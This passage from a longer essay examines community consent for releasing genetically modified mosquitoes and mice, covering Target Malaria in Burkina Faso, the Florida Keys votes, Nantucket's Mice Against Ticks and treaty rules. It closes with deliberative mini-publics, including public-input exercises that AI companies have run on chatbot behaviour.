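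The workshop also chose the term "community agreement". Participants thought "consent" suggested individual rights, while free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) suggested indigenous peoples, and the project was not working in areas with recognised indigenous groups. They defined community agreement as permission to proceed on negotiated conditions, "with all relevant stakeholders having provided informed approval". Read literally, this would give every stakeholder a veto, but participants also expected some members of an agreeing community to remain opposed, and hoped they would at least accept the process.

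### How Bana reached its decision

The project's own staff wrote the main account, *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021). It describes how the team first sorted people by their distance from the experiment. People who lived close enough to have an immediate interest in it formed the "community", which would decide. Ministries, campaign groups and others with a professional or personal interest were "stakeholders", whom the team would inform and sometimes consult. Everyone else was the public. Limiting the community to one village was reasonable for sterile males, because they leave no descendants.

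Bana had several groups and no single obvious leader. The Bobo founded the village and still count as its original people, while Mossi and Fulani families count as later arrivals however long they have lived there. IRSS researchers held 35 long interviews and 15 group discussions to learn who held power, formally or informally, and whom each group trusted.

The project was also responsible for informing the village. Its staff worked out a glossary with residents, who had no word for "gene". The staff brought live mosquitoes and large picture cards, staged a play, and held meetings up to once a week at critical times. They also trained 43 young villagers to collect mosquitoes, and the trainees passed on what they had learned.

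For some years the lessons left out gene drives, the most important part of the plan. Scientific American's *A Revolutionary Genetic Experiment is Planned for a West African Village* reports that staff had not yet told villagers about them when a reporter visited in late 2016. Delphine Thizy, who directed the project's engagement work, said that the team did not want people to expect a miracle cure soon, and that gene drives are hard to understand. Both are sensible reasons for teaching the subject gradually. But the Saami Council refused a harmless balloon flight because of where it might lead, and nobody in Bana could have made a similar objection without knowing that gene drives were the project's final stage.

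In September 2017 three auditors checked whether the village was ready to decide. Two worked for Target Malaria outside Burkina Faso and the third was an external expert. They judged that people in Bana understood the essentials, but that people in Souroukoudingan, in the wider region and at national level still understood them less well. The project gave those groups more information, checked again, and only then asked Bana for a formal decision.

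The researchers worked with residents to list people who could speak for the village. They checked the list with women, young people and minorities, and presented it to an open meeting. They and the villagers had long discussions about how to record the decision, because villagers valued a person's spoken word and the researchers needed written evidence. The chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council signed a four-page form. They gave their approval in 2018, and the team asked them to confirm it verbally before the release.

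Dissenters could use a complaints procedure. The auditors also interviewed women, young people and members of ethnic minorities, who supported the choice of representatives. A later survey found no significant difference between the views of these groups and those of the majority. Pare Toe and colleagues do not say how many objectors would have stopped the release.

On 1 July 2019 the team released about 6,400 sterile males in Bana, along with some 8,500 unmodified siblings, to learn how long the sterile males lived and how far they flew. The sterile males died sooner than their unmodified siblings.

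### What people in Bana understood and hoped for

The project's surveys suggest that villagers learned a lot about mosquitoes between 2014, when the lessons were starting, and early 2019, four months before the release.

| Belief among people surveyed in Bana | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| There are many kinds of mosquito (true) | 69% | 93% |
| Male mosquitoes transmit malaria (false) | 78% | 10% |
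| Mosquitoes gather in swarms (true) | 4% | 53% |
| Swarms play a role in mating (true) | 3% | 30% |

In the 2019 survey, 143 of 148 people agreed with the research going ahead in their village. Pare Toe and colleagues report that only 76 of 126 could describe a release of males that would have no offspring with wild females. They give this as 56%, but 76 of 126 is 60%. Since hardly anyone disagreed, more than forty people must have agreed to the release without being able to describe it.

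That is not unusual, since many patients consent to operations they could not explain. However, the interviewers came from the institute that wanted to release the mosquitoes, and some villagers might have been too polite to object. The interviewers also usually spoke to the head of the household, typically its oldest member, so a young wife with doubts was less likely to be asked.

Barry, Toe and colleagues (2020), in *Motivations and expectations driving community participation in entomological research projects*, interviewed 85 residents before any modified mosquitoes had arrived in the village. The main reason they gave for taking part was protection from mosquitoes and malaria, although staff had repeatedly explained that the research was not meant to provide any. Their belief that it did was understandable, since a sprayed bedroom does have fewer mosquitoes for a while. One elder told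 the visiting reporter that malaria had fallen since the work began.

Residents also mentioned pay, new skills, the village's prestige and a future without malaria. A young mosquito collector compared the project to buying cattle that his children could still use after his death. None of these motives invalidates consent, since people often accept risks for money or for their children. Mistaking research for treatment is more serious, because someone might agree in order to get a benefit that doesn't exist. But the interviews were about collecting mosquitoes, so they do not establish that people expected the sterile males to protect them.

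### Moloo's objection and the project's reply

The journalist Zahra Moloo visited the area twice, first with two activists and then with a translator. Writing for Project Syndicate in 2018, she argued that the project was far from having the villages' free, prior and informed consent, which countries had just written into a UN biodiversity agreement on gene drives. People with political authority in the centre of Bana knew about the project and were hostile to her. People on the outskirts talked more freely but knew much less about the project. Officials in the nearby village of Nasso had met the project's staff and still had questions about possible harm.

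Moloo does not report how many people she interviewed, and her article predates the survey of every household in Bana. Her point that winds can carry mosquitoes for hundreds of miles matters a great deal for a gene drive but very little for sterile males. The hostility she met is harder to interpret. Village leaders may have been tired of activists, but if they discouraged their neighbours from talking to critics, near-unanimous support in a survey is less reassuring.

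Her best argument was that local people got all their information from the organisation that wanted their agreement. The later survey does not refute this, because a villager can understand and repeat the project's explanation without ever having heard anyone argue against it.

Target Malaria responded to demands for individual consent by saying that getting it from everyone affected was "not logistically possible". Moloo thought that consent was both necessary and hard to obtain because the technology reaches so many people. She was right that this difficulty does not excuse a weak procedure, but she did not say how much agreement would be enough.

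In their 2021 paper, Pare Toe and colleagues point out that critics who described villagers as "guinea pigs" never mentioned the ethics committee or the biosafety agency's public consultation. They suggest these critics either did not know about such checks or did not trust them. They also concede that neither body published its findings before the study began, which made the checks hard for outsiders to trust.

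### The revised model of 2023

The next mosquitoes required a new procedure because they would be fertile, so they would last longer and spread further than sterile males, though much less than a gene drive. Target Malaria's *Our community agreement model* (2023) distinguishes "release" communities, which decide whether a release may happen, from "monitoring" communities nearby. The project informs the monitoring communities and asks their permission to collect mosquitoes there, but they have no vote on the release, even though a few of the released mosquitoes may fly into their villages.

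The model contains 13 commitments rather than a fixed procedure. The project and the community decide together where the community's boundaries lie and how to reach a decision. Staff must be open about the project's ultimate aims, which should prevent a repeat of the early silence about gene drives. They must also listen to dissenters and keep considering whether the community should revisit its decision. But the project still provides the information, and the model doesn't specify how much opposition would require a release to stop.

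Its designers, Sykes, Bigirwenkya and colleagues (2024), acknowledge in *Procedural legitimacy* that some problems remain unsolved. Outside observers had questioned whether the right people decided for Bana. Work there had begun more than five years before the release, and the project could not spend as much time and as many staff on every village in a larger programme. The project consulted dozens of experts, who concluded that no single definition of "community" would work everywhere.

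The team had originally wanted a model for gene drives as well, but put this off because too much was unknown, including how a trial would work and how neighbouring countries would deal with mosquitoes that crossed their borders. Participants in the 2021 workshop had already asked what should happen if a release covered several communities that disagreed, but they left the question open because trials on that scale were not close.

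### July and August 2025

On 11 July 2025 the National Biosafety Agency authorised the release of fertile "male bias" mosquitoes. These males carry an enzyme that cuts up the X chromosome while they make sperm, so about 95% of their offspring in the laboratory were male. The national environmental agency gave a favourable opinion on 15 July, and the Ethics Committee for Health Research also approved. Target Malaria (2025) reports that the villages at the field sites agreed too.

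The team released about 16,000 of the males in Souroukoudingan on 11 August. The same day, CVAB, a group of Burkinabè organisations that monitors biotechnology, called for the suspension of the permit and the publication of the documents behind it.

Police sealed offices and laboratories at the institute on 18 August. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, quotes the minutes of a later meeting at which researchers complained of being "treated like criminals". Officers had searched them and their cars for mosquitoes.

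On 22 August the research ministry announced the end of all Target Malaria's activities in the country. Scientists killed the mosquitoes left in the laboratory, and the government sent a team to spray insecticide in Souroukoudingan. The ministry supervised the biosafety agency that had authorised the release six weeks earlier.

### Why the government stopped it

T-invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) argues that Russian disinformation contributed to the shutdown. In 2024, fake social media accounts that also posted pro-Russian material accused Target Malaria of spreading disease and using mosquitoes as weapons. Russia has a lot of influence in Burkina Faso. Joseph Siegle, of a research centre funded by the US Department of Defense, considers it reasonable to assume that Russian agents were involved, but he admits that outsiders do not know how the government makes decisions. A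 French agency that tracks foreign interference also warns against overestimating the Russian outlet most often blamed for such campaigns. There is good evidence that people spread lies about the project, but little evidence that the lies caused the shutdown.

The government also had political reasons. Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in a coup in 2022, has built his rule around independence from foreign powers. His government has revoked the licences of several international organisations, according to Pulse Kenya's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates-backed anti-malaria project* (2025). A project with American money and mosquito eggs from London and Italy was an easy target. But this does not explain the timing, since Traoré's research minister had visited the institute and expressed support in March 2024, and his agencies were still issuing permits in July 2025.

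People had been suspicious of foreign money long before Traoré. Kadidia Ouattara, a volunteer who promoted the project in Bobo-Dioulasso, told the visiting reporter that a butcher thought she was getting money from white people. Burkinabè farmers had also tried genetically modified cotton from the American company Monsanto, but their association gave it up in 2016 after protests and complaints about quality.

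Local opponents had formed their views without a foreign government's influence. Ali Tapsoba, a CVAB member who also leads an organisation campaigning for ecological farming, had opposed the project almost from its start. He argued that the effects of gene drives on health and ecosystems were unknown and perhaps irreversible, and he wanted safer alternatives (APA News, 2025). According to T-invariant, CVAB's demand of 11 August was probably the final push. The only evidence given is that the raid came a week later.

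CVAB's demand for documents was reasonable, regardless of its members' views on mosquitoes. Pare Toe and colleagues had conceded four years earlier that the official checks were largely hidden from the public. Publishing the documents might not have satisfied Tapsoba, but it would have given undecided people a source of information other than rumours.

The government cited a lack of public support, according to a summary of Kupferschmidt's report. Sylvestre Tiemtoré, who ran a network representing more than half of the country's non-governmental organisations, had warned the project about this in its early years. He described a 2016 meeting with Target Malaria as "very heated". He wanted further meetings for health organisations from all 13 regions, and asked who would pay for the rooms and the coffee. Without these meetings, he predicted, people in the regions would reject the mosquitoes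 because they had not heard enough about them, and "they will have the right to be afraid".

The most plausible account combines these explanations. The government distrusted foreign projects and came under pressure over this one, which had determined critics and few prominent defenders outside science. False rumours probably made the project easier to attack. Naming a single cause would require knowing what happened inside a closed military government between 11 July and 18 August.

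### Why a village's yes did not secure a national one

Souroukoudingan could refuse to host the mosquitoes, but its agreement could not oblige the state to allow them, and Target Malaria never claimed that it could. The Gates Foundation had said years earlier that nobody would release gene-drive mosquitoes without the host country's agreement. In practice, the project had permits from the country's regulators, which are much narrower than a country's agreement. A permit records that an agency found one release lawful and acceptably safe, but it does not commit a minister to defend the project when it becomes unpopular.

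The villagers and the national critics were also judging different proposals. The people of Souroukoudingan had agreed to a small release of mosquitoes without a gene drive, while CVAB objected mainly to the gene drives planned for later. Someone could consistently accept the release and reject the wider programme. More work in the village would not have settled the argument about the programme, because the programme's effects would reach far beyond the village.

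The project put the most effort into engaging people who lived near the release. That made sense for the immediate physical risk, which was greatest there, but political opposition was not concentrated in the same place. People in Bana had plays, picture cards and frequent meetings, while the public elsewhere got press releases, newspaper articles and radio broadcasts, later and less often. A team cannot hold weekly meetings with more than 20 million people, but it could have paid for Tiemtoré's regional meetings and invited opponents to speak at them.

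Traoré had suspended the constitution and there was no vote on the mosquitoes, so the shutdown should not be treated as the Burkinabè people's refusal. In neighbouring Mali, a 2025 survey, *Awareness, Risk Perceptions and Acceptability of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes for Malaria Control*, found that few household heads had heard of modified mosquitoes, but 77% accepted them after hearing a standard explanation. That acceptance may not last once hostile rumours spread, and opinion in Burkina Faso may differ. Still, the survey gives some reason to doubt that a well-informed Burkinabè public would inevitably have said no.

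A national debate might not have saved the project either, because a government that does not face elections can close even a popular programme. But a debate would have shown how strong the opposition was before the release, and a minister might have found it harder to cite a lack of public support if people across the country had already discussed the plan and backed it.

### Since the shutdown

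The decision surprised Target Malaria's team in Uganda. Its leader, Jonathan Kayondo, told Nakkazi that the Burkinabè scientists had gone through all the regulatory approvals and "were not operating illegally" (*Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research*, 2025). The Ugandan team lost the data it had hoped to use, and faced delays and higher costs. The consortium's partner in Mali had already left in 2023 (Dicko, Kodio and colleagues, *Stakeholder engagement in the development of genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control*, 2024). By August 2026 the Ugandans were still working with regulators and communities, but had no releases planned.

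Burkina Faso reported 32% fewer malaria cases and 44% fewer malaria deaths in 2025 than in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). The modified mosquitoes did not cause the decline, since they were never meant to reduce malaria. The decline strengthens the argument for existing methods, though the country still recorded about 7.3 million cases.

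Other countries are now considering genetically modified mosquitoes. In October 2026 the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced a study of them in Djibouti (*New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*). Equatorial Guinea is considering gene drives with the University of California Malaria Initiative.

Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* proposes that developers in such countries stop being the main sponsors, advocates and judges of their own technology. National authorities would approve each trial, and independent African-led groups would run it and work with local communities. This would address Moloo's best point, that villagers depend on the developer for their information. But the arrangement relies on governments that people trust to represent them. Equatorial Guinea has a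 long history of authoritarian rule, so its government could approve a gene drive without the public having much say.

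## Local votes and international rules for releasing engineered organisms

The government of Burkina Faso stopped Target Malaria without asking voters. Officials in the Florida Keys held two votes on genetically modified mosquitoes on the same day in November 2016, with opposite results.

### Two votes in the Florida Keys

The mosquitoes came from the British company Oxitec and carried no gene drive. Oxitec had engineered male *Aedes aegypti*, a species that spreads Zika and dengue, to carry a gene that kills most of their offspring before they can breed. Male mosquitoes don't bite, and the gene soon disappears unless someone keeps releasing engineered males.

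Oxitec spent five years seeking federal approval with the help of local officials, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved a trial in August 2016. The company had chosen Key Haven, a small community where seawater and a main road isolate the mosquitoes, according to KFF Health News. Many people in the Keys objected, so the local mosquito control district put the trial to two nonbinding votes, according to the O'Neill Institute at Georgetown University. One was for residents of Key Haven and the other for all of Monroe County, which contains the Keys.

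According to ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida*, Key Haven voters had to say whether they favoured an "effectiveness trial in Key Haven" that would use genetically modified mosquitoes to suppress an invasive, disease-carrying species. The wording was mildly favourable to Oxitec, since it mentioned the trial's purpose but none of the objections. Key Haven still voted no, by 65% to 35%. The rest of the county voted yes, by 58% to 42%, on a similar question about a trial somewhere in the county, WLRN (2016) reported with one precinct still to count.

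The district's elected board was free to ignore both results, but most of its members had said they would respect the voters' wishes, according to the Cayman Compass. Voters could also influence the board more directly, because three of its five seats were on the same ballot. They re-elected one member and removed another who had served for 20 years.

Phil Goodman, the board's chairman, thought people in Key Haven had received bad information about safety, and expected the board to find another site. They may have, but supporters of the trial had put up signs and sent leaflets around the Keys, and a simpler explanation for Key Haven's different vote is that its residents lived next to the release site. The board then approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two, as Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* reports. Oxitec never held the trial in Key Haven.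 In 2021 it released a newer strain on other islands in the Keys, with approval from federal regulators and the board but without another referendum.

### How the boundary decided the result

About 40,000 people voted on the county question. Suppose 1,000 of them lived in Key Haven. Opponents would have led there by 300 votes, while supporters led by more than 6,000 elsewhere, so Key Haven's objection would hardly have shown in the total. If Key Haven supplies a share *w* of the voters, the overall yes vote is

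0.58 − 0.23*w*,

which falls below half once *w* passes about 35%.

| Key Haven's share of the voters | 2.5% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes vote | 57% | 56% | 51% | 49% | 35% |

The answer changes from yes to no across this table, although nobody changes their mind.

Varelius proposes that people should have more say when they have more at stake, but this would not easily have let Key Haven block the trial. With 1,000 voters there, each of their votes would have had to count about 21 times as much as anyone else's to defeat it. A weighting that large is hard to justify when the mosquitoes do not bite and most of their offspring die, although residents could fairly reply that they were being asked to trust the company on both points.

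The county line was also a questionable boundary for the vote. As of early November 2016, all the mosquito-borne Zika infections acquired in the 50 states had come from the Miami area, in a different county. Miami-Dade was considering using the same mosquitoes and watching the trial closely. Its residents had no vote, though they had perhaps the most to gain from knowing whether the method worked.

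The two results are compatible, because someone may want a trial but not in their own street. Key Haven refused to host the mosquitoes, much as the Saami Council refused to host a balloon, while the county agreed that the district should try the method somewhere. Moving the trial respected both answers. Goodman pointed out that only two precincts in the county had voted against the mosquitoes, which left the board many other possible sites. However, a precinct that voted for a trial somewhere in the county had not necessarily agreed to host it. The board would have had a stronger claim to consent in 2021 if it had asked the new host communities separately, as it had asked Key Haven.

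### Asking before the mice existed

A referendum usually comes late, when the organism is ready and the site has been chosen. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist whose 2014 paper explained how to build a gene drive with CRISPR, tried starting much earlier. In 2016 he took an idea to residents of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two Massachusetts islands where Lyme disease is common. Ticks pick up the bacteria that cause it from small animals, especially white-footed mice, and pass them to people. Before anyone had made such a mouse, Esvelt suggested engineering mice that would be immune and whose young would inherit the immunity.

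Tick-borne disease has affected nearly 40% of Nantucket's population, according to the MIT Media Lab. The island's Board of Health appointed residents to a steering committee that directs the Mice Against Ticks project with the scientists. The plan is to first release thousands of immune mice on a mostly uninhabited island and watch them for years. An independent safety board would judge the results and report to the people of Nantucket, giving them the independent information that Moloo found missing in Bana. Residents would then decide whether to allow the mice on Nantucket.

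The committee can influence what the scientists build, but it cannot authorise a release by itself. Local, state and federal regulators and the residents of each island would have to approve it.

Residents at the early meetings were uneasy about foreign DNA, so the researchers decided to use only DNA from white-footed mice if they could. This ruled out a gene drive, which needs a cutting enzyme that mice do not have. Without a drive, the protective gene would not become more common by itself. If the researchers released as many immune mice as there were wild ones, each with two copies of the gene, and all of them mated at random, 75% of the next generation would inherit at least one copy. Releasing twice as many would raise the share to 89%. The researchers therefore expect to need hundreds of thousands of mice, where a gene drive might have needed very few.

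A late referendum could not have produced this compromise. People who liked the idea of immune mice but disliked gene drives would have had to accept the drive or give up the mice. Hansson criticised informed consent for the same reason. Esvelt wants to involve people early partly because scientists can still change course easily, before they have spent years and a lot of money on one design. He also wants to protect the technology from mistrust and misuse, and said in an article on the MIT Media Lab website that he hopes the project will set "a precedent for how this is done".

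Esvelt is right that early involvement gives people influence that a yes or no cannot, but the later decision is still necessary. A resident who liked the idea of an immune mouse in 2016 has not agreed to whatever the laboratory eventually breeds. Committee members who have spent years on a project may also find it hard to recommend abandoning it, which is a reason to keep the final decision with people who haven't worked on it.

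The facts can also change in the meantime. The Vineyard Gazette has reported that shrews, not mice, could be the main source of Lyme disease on Martha's Vineyard. If so, immune mice would do much less good there, and early supporters of the project would have good reason to reconsider. *Popular summer destination ravaged by Lyme disease bets on radical new solution* (McGreal, 2026) reports that researchers were still exploring the idea in June 2026. Ten years is a long wait on islands where people keep falling ill, but much of the delay comes from the difficulty of engineering a wild mouse and would have happened even without any meetings.

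It is also hard to decide who should vote on the islands. Summer visitors catch Lyme disease, and many own houses there, but a ballot limited to registered voters would exclude them because they vote elsewhere. Including everyone who visits would let people who stay for a week outvote those who live with the mice all year. Seasonal residents who spend months on the islands probably deserve a hearing, and perhaps seats on a committee, even if they do not get a vote.

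### The biodiversity treaty's rule on gene drives

The sea mostly confines Nantucket's mice to the island, but other organisms can travel further. For those, the nearest thing to a worldwide consent rule comes from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty with 196 parties. Hundreds of organisations and several governments had called for a moratorium on releasing gene drives, but in November 2018 the parties adopted conditions instead. Under decision 14/19, governments should "only consider" introducing gene-drive organisms into the environment, even for an experiment, once the risks of that particular case have been assessed and measures taken to limit the harm. Governments should also address the consent of "potentially affected indigenous peoples and local communities".

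The condition on consent contains so many qualifications that a government could satisfy it in very different ways.

| Wording of the decision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "Calls upon" governments | They may decline, since this is a request |
| "Where appropriate" | Governments judge whether consent is needed at all |
| "Free, prior and informed consent" or "approval and involvement", among other terms | Governments can choose a phrase that does not mention consent |
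| "Sought or obtained" | Asking may be enough, even if the answer is no |
| "In accordance with national circumstances and legislation" | A country's own laws may settle the matter |

GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, described the decision as requiring governments to seek the approval of affected communities before considering any release. That is what campaigners wanted, but the text is much weaker. A government could read "sought or obtained" as allowing an official to ask a village for its consent, receive a refusal and go ahead. The rule also covers only indigenous peoples and local communities, so residents of a large city might not qualify, even if many of the mosquitoes reached them.

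The treaty is legally binding, but decisions that call upon its parties to do something generally are not. Such decisions can still matter, because a national regulator may adopt the wording and critics can hold a developer to it, as Moloo tried to do with Target Malaria a few weeks after the decision. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and the Holy See is also outside it. The decision addresses "other Governments" as well as parties, but a country that has not joined has even less reason to feel bound. The American absence matters because much of the money and scientific work behind gene drives comes from the United States.

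The parties' way of making decisions helps explain the vague wording. They normally decide by consensus, so a determined government can hold up a text it dislikes, which is Hansson's veto problem among states. A clear duty to obtain consent would have had to satisfy governments that wanted a moratorium, others that wanted to use the technology, and others that did not want outsiders telling them how to treat their own minorities.

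Later decisions have added more guidance than obligation. In October 2024, countries that belong to the Cartagena Protocol, the treaty's agreement on the safe handling of modified organisms, adopted *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024). The accompanying guidance on gene drives is voluntary and covers socioeconomic, cultural and ethical questions under "related issues", separately from the risk assessment. In its *Outcome Statement* (2024), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research welcomed the guidance as a turning point. It may well be one for researchers, because it gives regulators who have never handled a gene drive somewhere to start, but it gives communities no new power to refuse a release.

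The parties returned to the subject in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. An August draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), was full of square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed on. They could not agree whether to "remind" or "urge" governments to be cautious. One line without brackets said that users of a plan for training and sharing technology should "ensure" free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), in accordance with "national priorities and circumstances". "Ensure" is stronger than "sought or obtained", but the plan's actions are voluntary and it does not regulate releases.

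The UN Biodiversity Conference ended with decisions on synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The parties also agreed on rules for a permanent body on the role of indigenous peoples and local communities. This should give these groups a steadier voice in negotiations, but not a veto over releases.

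### A moratorium that failed by one vote

Campaigners came much closer to a moratorium at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members are governments, non-governmental organisations and indigenous peoples' organisations. In Abu Dhabi in October 2025, the members voted on a motion calling for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. GMWatch (2025) reported that the motion lost by one vote. The IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) includes an alternative version that would have softened the title to "precautionary deferment".

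Members also adopted a policy on synthetic biology, with 88% in favour according to Revive & Restore (2025), which promotes genetic techniques in conservation. The policy covers medical and agricultural uses that might affect nature (IUCN, 2025), so it includes mosquitoes engineered to fight malaria. Members could comment on two drafts before the congress.

Revive & Restore called the result a choice of "hope over restriction", while GMWatch published an account describing it as a betrayal of conservation's principles. Neither description fits the numbers well. If about half the members supported a moratorium and 88% supported the policy, a large group must have voted for both. These members presumably wanted rules for the technology and no releases for now, which are compatible aims.

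Neither vote could authorise or forbid a release, because IUCN resolutions do not bind governments, but a moratorium would have given opponents a powerful argument in national debates. Because the margin was one vote, the result depended on which organisations had joined the union and sent a delegate. People living where engineered animals might be released had no say unless a member represented them.

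### When the organism crosses a border

If Oxitec's mosquitoes had carried a gene drive, moving the trial to another island would not have respected Key Haven's refusal, because the drive could have reached Key Haven anyway. The county's approval would not have been enough either, since ships and cars carry *Aedes aegypti* to places that never voted. The compromise in the Keys worked because the modified mosquitoes died out, so the referendum only had to settle where to release them.

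A local referendum can authorise a project whose effects stay within the community. Letting everyone within a gene drive's range vote might mean polling a continent, and voters in a few populous countries could then overrule a small one. Key Haven would have been overruled in the same way if the board had followed only the county vote.

A steering committee has less formal authority than an electorate, but it can influence a project's design so that fewer outsiders are affected. Residents of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard steered the scientists away from a gene drive, which helped keep the mice's effects largely among the people Esvelt had asked. A few mice might reach the mainland on a ferry, but their genes would probably stay rare among the millions of mice there. AI developers face a similar design choice when they decide whether to publish a model's weights. Limiting spread is much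 less useful against malaria in rural Africa, where mosquitoes occupy an enormous area and the main attraction of a gene drive is that nobody has to keep releasing more mosquitoes.

Only governments can make an agreement that binds several countries, and the existing one, the Cartagena Protocol, has a large gap. Anyone who wants to ship a living modified organism to another country for release there must normally get that country's consent first. If the organism crosses the border unaided, the government responsible must notify and consult the countries it may affect when significant harm is likely, but it does not need their permission. This is workable for seeds, which mostly cross borders as cargo, but gene-drive mosquitoes can fly into a country that never agreed to their release. A successful drive released in Burkina Faso could reach all six of its neighbours.

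Governments could close the gap by requiring every country in the organism's expected range to agree before anyone releases it. A single refusal would leave people in the other countries exposed to malaria, so governments might prefer a regional majority vote, with compensation for countries that voted no and a duty to pay for any damage. Either rule would secure only the consent of governments. An unelected military ruler could cast his country's vote, and the villagers living with the mosquitoes might learn of it afterwards. A regional agreement would therefore also need a local process like the Nantucket committee or the Key Haven ballot in each country, and a rule for cases where a government approves a release that people living nearby reject.

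## Public deliberation experiments, including those run by AI companies

Organisers of a mini-public choose ordinary people by lot, so that the group resembles the population, and give them time and information that most voters never get. The method tries to avoid two problems. Voters in Key Haven had only a ballot question, some leaflets and what they had heard from their neighbours. Nantucket's steering committee has had years to study its mice, but the Board of Health appointed its members, who may not think like the rest of the island. Since 2022, AI companies have used parts of the mini-public method to ask people about their products.

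### How a mini-public works

Organisers usually begin by inviting several thousand people at random, and most of them decline. A second lottery among those who accept, known as stratified selection, fills quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education so that the panel matches the census. Panel members read briefing material, question experts who disagree with one another, and talk in small groups. A facilitator keeps the most confident people from dominating the discussion. The panel then drafts recommendations and votes on them.

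Snohomish County, in Washington State, used this method in 2026 to work out how its government should use AI. As New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes, 40 residents chosen by lot met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Each resident put in at least 25 hours, for a total of over 1,000.

Forty people is a small sample. If organisers draw *n* people purely at random, the margin of error for an evenly divided question is about 98/√*n* percentage points, or about 15.5 points for forty people.

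| People drawn at random | 40 | 100 | 1,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of error, in points | 15 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |

A vote of 55 to 45 on a panel of 100 is therefore weak evidence of which side would win if the whole population went through the same process. A vote of 60 to 40 is stronger evidence, because if the population would split evenly, a random panel would give a particular side 60 or more votes only about 3% of the time.

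A world panel of 100 people, drawn in proportion to population, would include about four Americans. Burkina Faso, with more than 20 million people, would have no member on roughly three out of four such panels. Selecting members this way treats individuals equally, but a government might not accept a verdict from a panel that included none of its citizens.

These margins account only for random variation in the draw. Suppose a fifth of the public is very worried about AI, and 8% of this group accept an invitation, compared with 3% of everyone else. Very worried people would then make up 40% of the volunteers. Quotas for age and education would barely correct this, so the organisers would also need a quota for attitudes to AI.

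By the end, the panel knows more than the public, so its verdict is an estimate of what everyone else would think after the same 25 hours. That is close to what Wong calls hypothetical consent, and people outside the panel may ask why it should bind them.

### Whether deliberation changes minds

The usual way to test whether deliberation changes people's views is to ask participants and a similar group that did not take part the same questions before and after. Without the second group, any change could be due to that week's news rather than the discussion. In 2019, an experiment called America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, with a comparison group at home. Democrats and Republicans who attended moved closer together on many of the policies that had divided them, and disliked each other less. This is good evidence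 that deliberation can change views, although it does not prove that the new views were wiser.

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) tested a faster and much cheaper version in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. With funding from OpenAI, they ran three trials on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars. Each took about two weeks and involved 1,500 or 1,600 Americans. A first group of 250 to 300 read about the issue online, typed their opinions and voted on one another's. Software picked out the opinions that had support across demographic groups, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, turned these into draft rules. Experts revised the draft, a second group commented on it, and a final group of 1,000 voted.

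Between 75% and 81% supported the finished guidelines. Even the guidelines on vaccines had at least 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. This is impressive for such a divisive subject, but the method partly guarantees it because the software discards whatever people disagree about. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the process does not directly handle questions that somebody has to decide without a consensus.

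Recruiting the participants cost roughly $10,000 per trial, or $6 to $8 per person. Participants earned $12 to $15 an hour, so the average person cannot have spent much more than 40 minutes on the task. Residents of Snohomish County spent nearly 40 times as long.

Konya and colleagues also asked participants before and after each dialogue whether the public had useful insights into how AI should answer difficult questions, and more said yes afterward. Support for the guidelines rose after participants went through them clause by clause. However, the study had no comparison group, and people who have just spent half an hour giving their opinions may think better of the public's opinions.

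When the psychologist Nick Pidgeon and his colleagues held deliberative workshops in Britain about the SPICE balloon, a geoengineering test, participants distinguished the test from the technology. Almost all of them were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with actually putting particles in the stratosphere.

People with a professional interest in SPICE made the same distinction but drew a different conclusion. Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo (2013), in *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*, report 29 interviews with campaigners, scientists and others, and a workshop for 15 people. They chose critical but constructive participants, so the results do not represent the public. Nearly everyone agreed that the test was physically safe but still contentious. "The purpose was the problem," one said. Stilgoe and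 colleagues found the same concern in an earlier public dialogue on synthetic biology, where people wanted to know what the research was for and why scientists wanted to do it. A company that wants to know whether people accept its technology should therefore expect them to ask why it is building the technology at all.

### What the companies asked

In each of the main exercises that AI companies have run or paid for, the company chose the subject.

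| Exercise | What the company wanted to know | Who took part | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forums, 2022–2024 | How to deal with bullying in virtual reality; later, how chatbots should treat users | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, then two groups of over 1,000 | The results informed Meta's policies and products |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Which rules a chatbot should follow | 1,002 American adults | A research model, and one clause for a released model |
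| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | How to collect the public's views on AI behaviour | Ten teams, each asked to involve at least 500 people | Prototypes and reports |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | Which of four answers to a prompt was best | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Some changes to OpenAI's rules for its models |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | What users hoped for and feared from AI | 80,508 users in 159 countries | Further studies |

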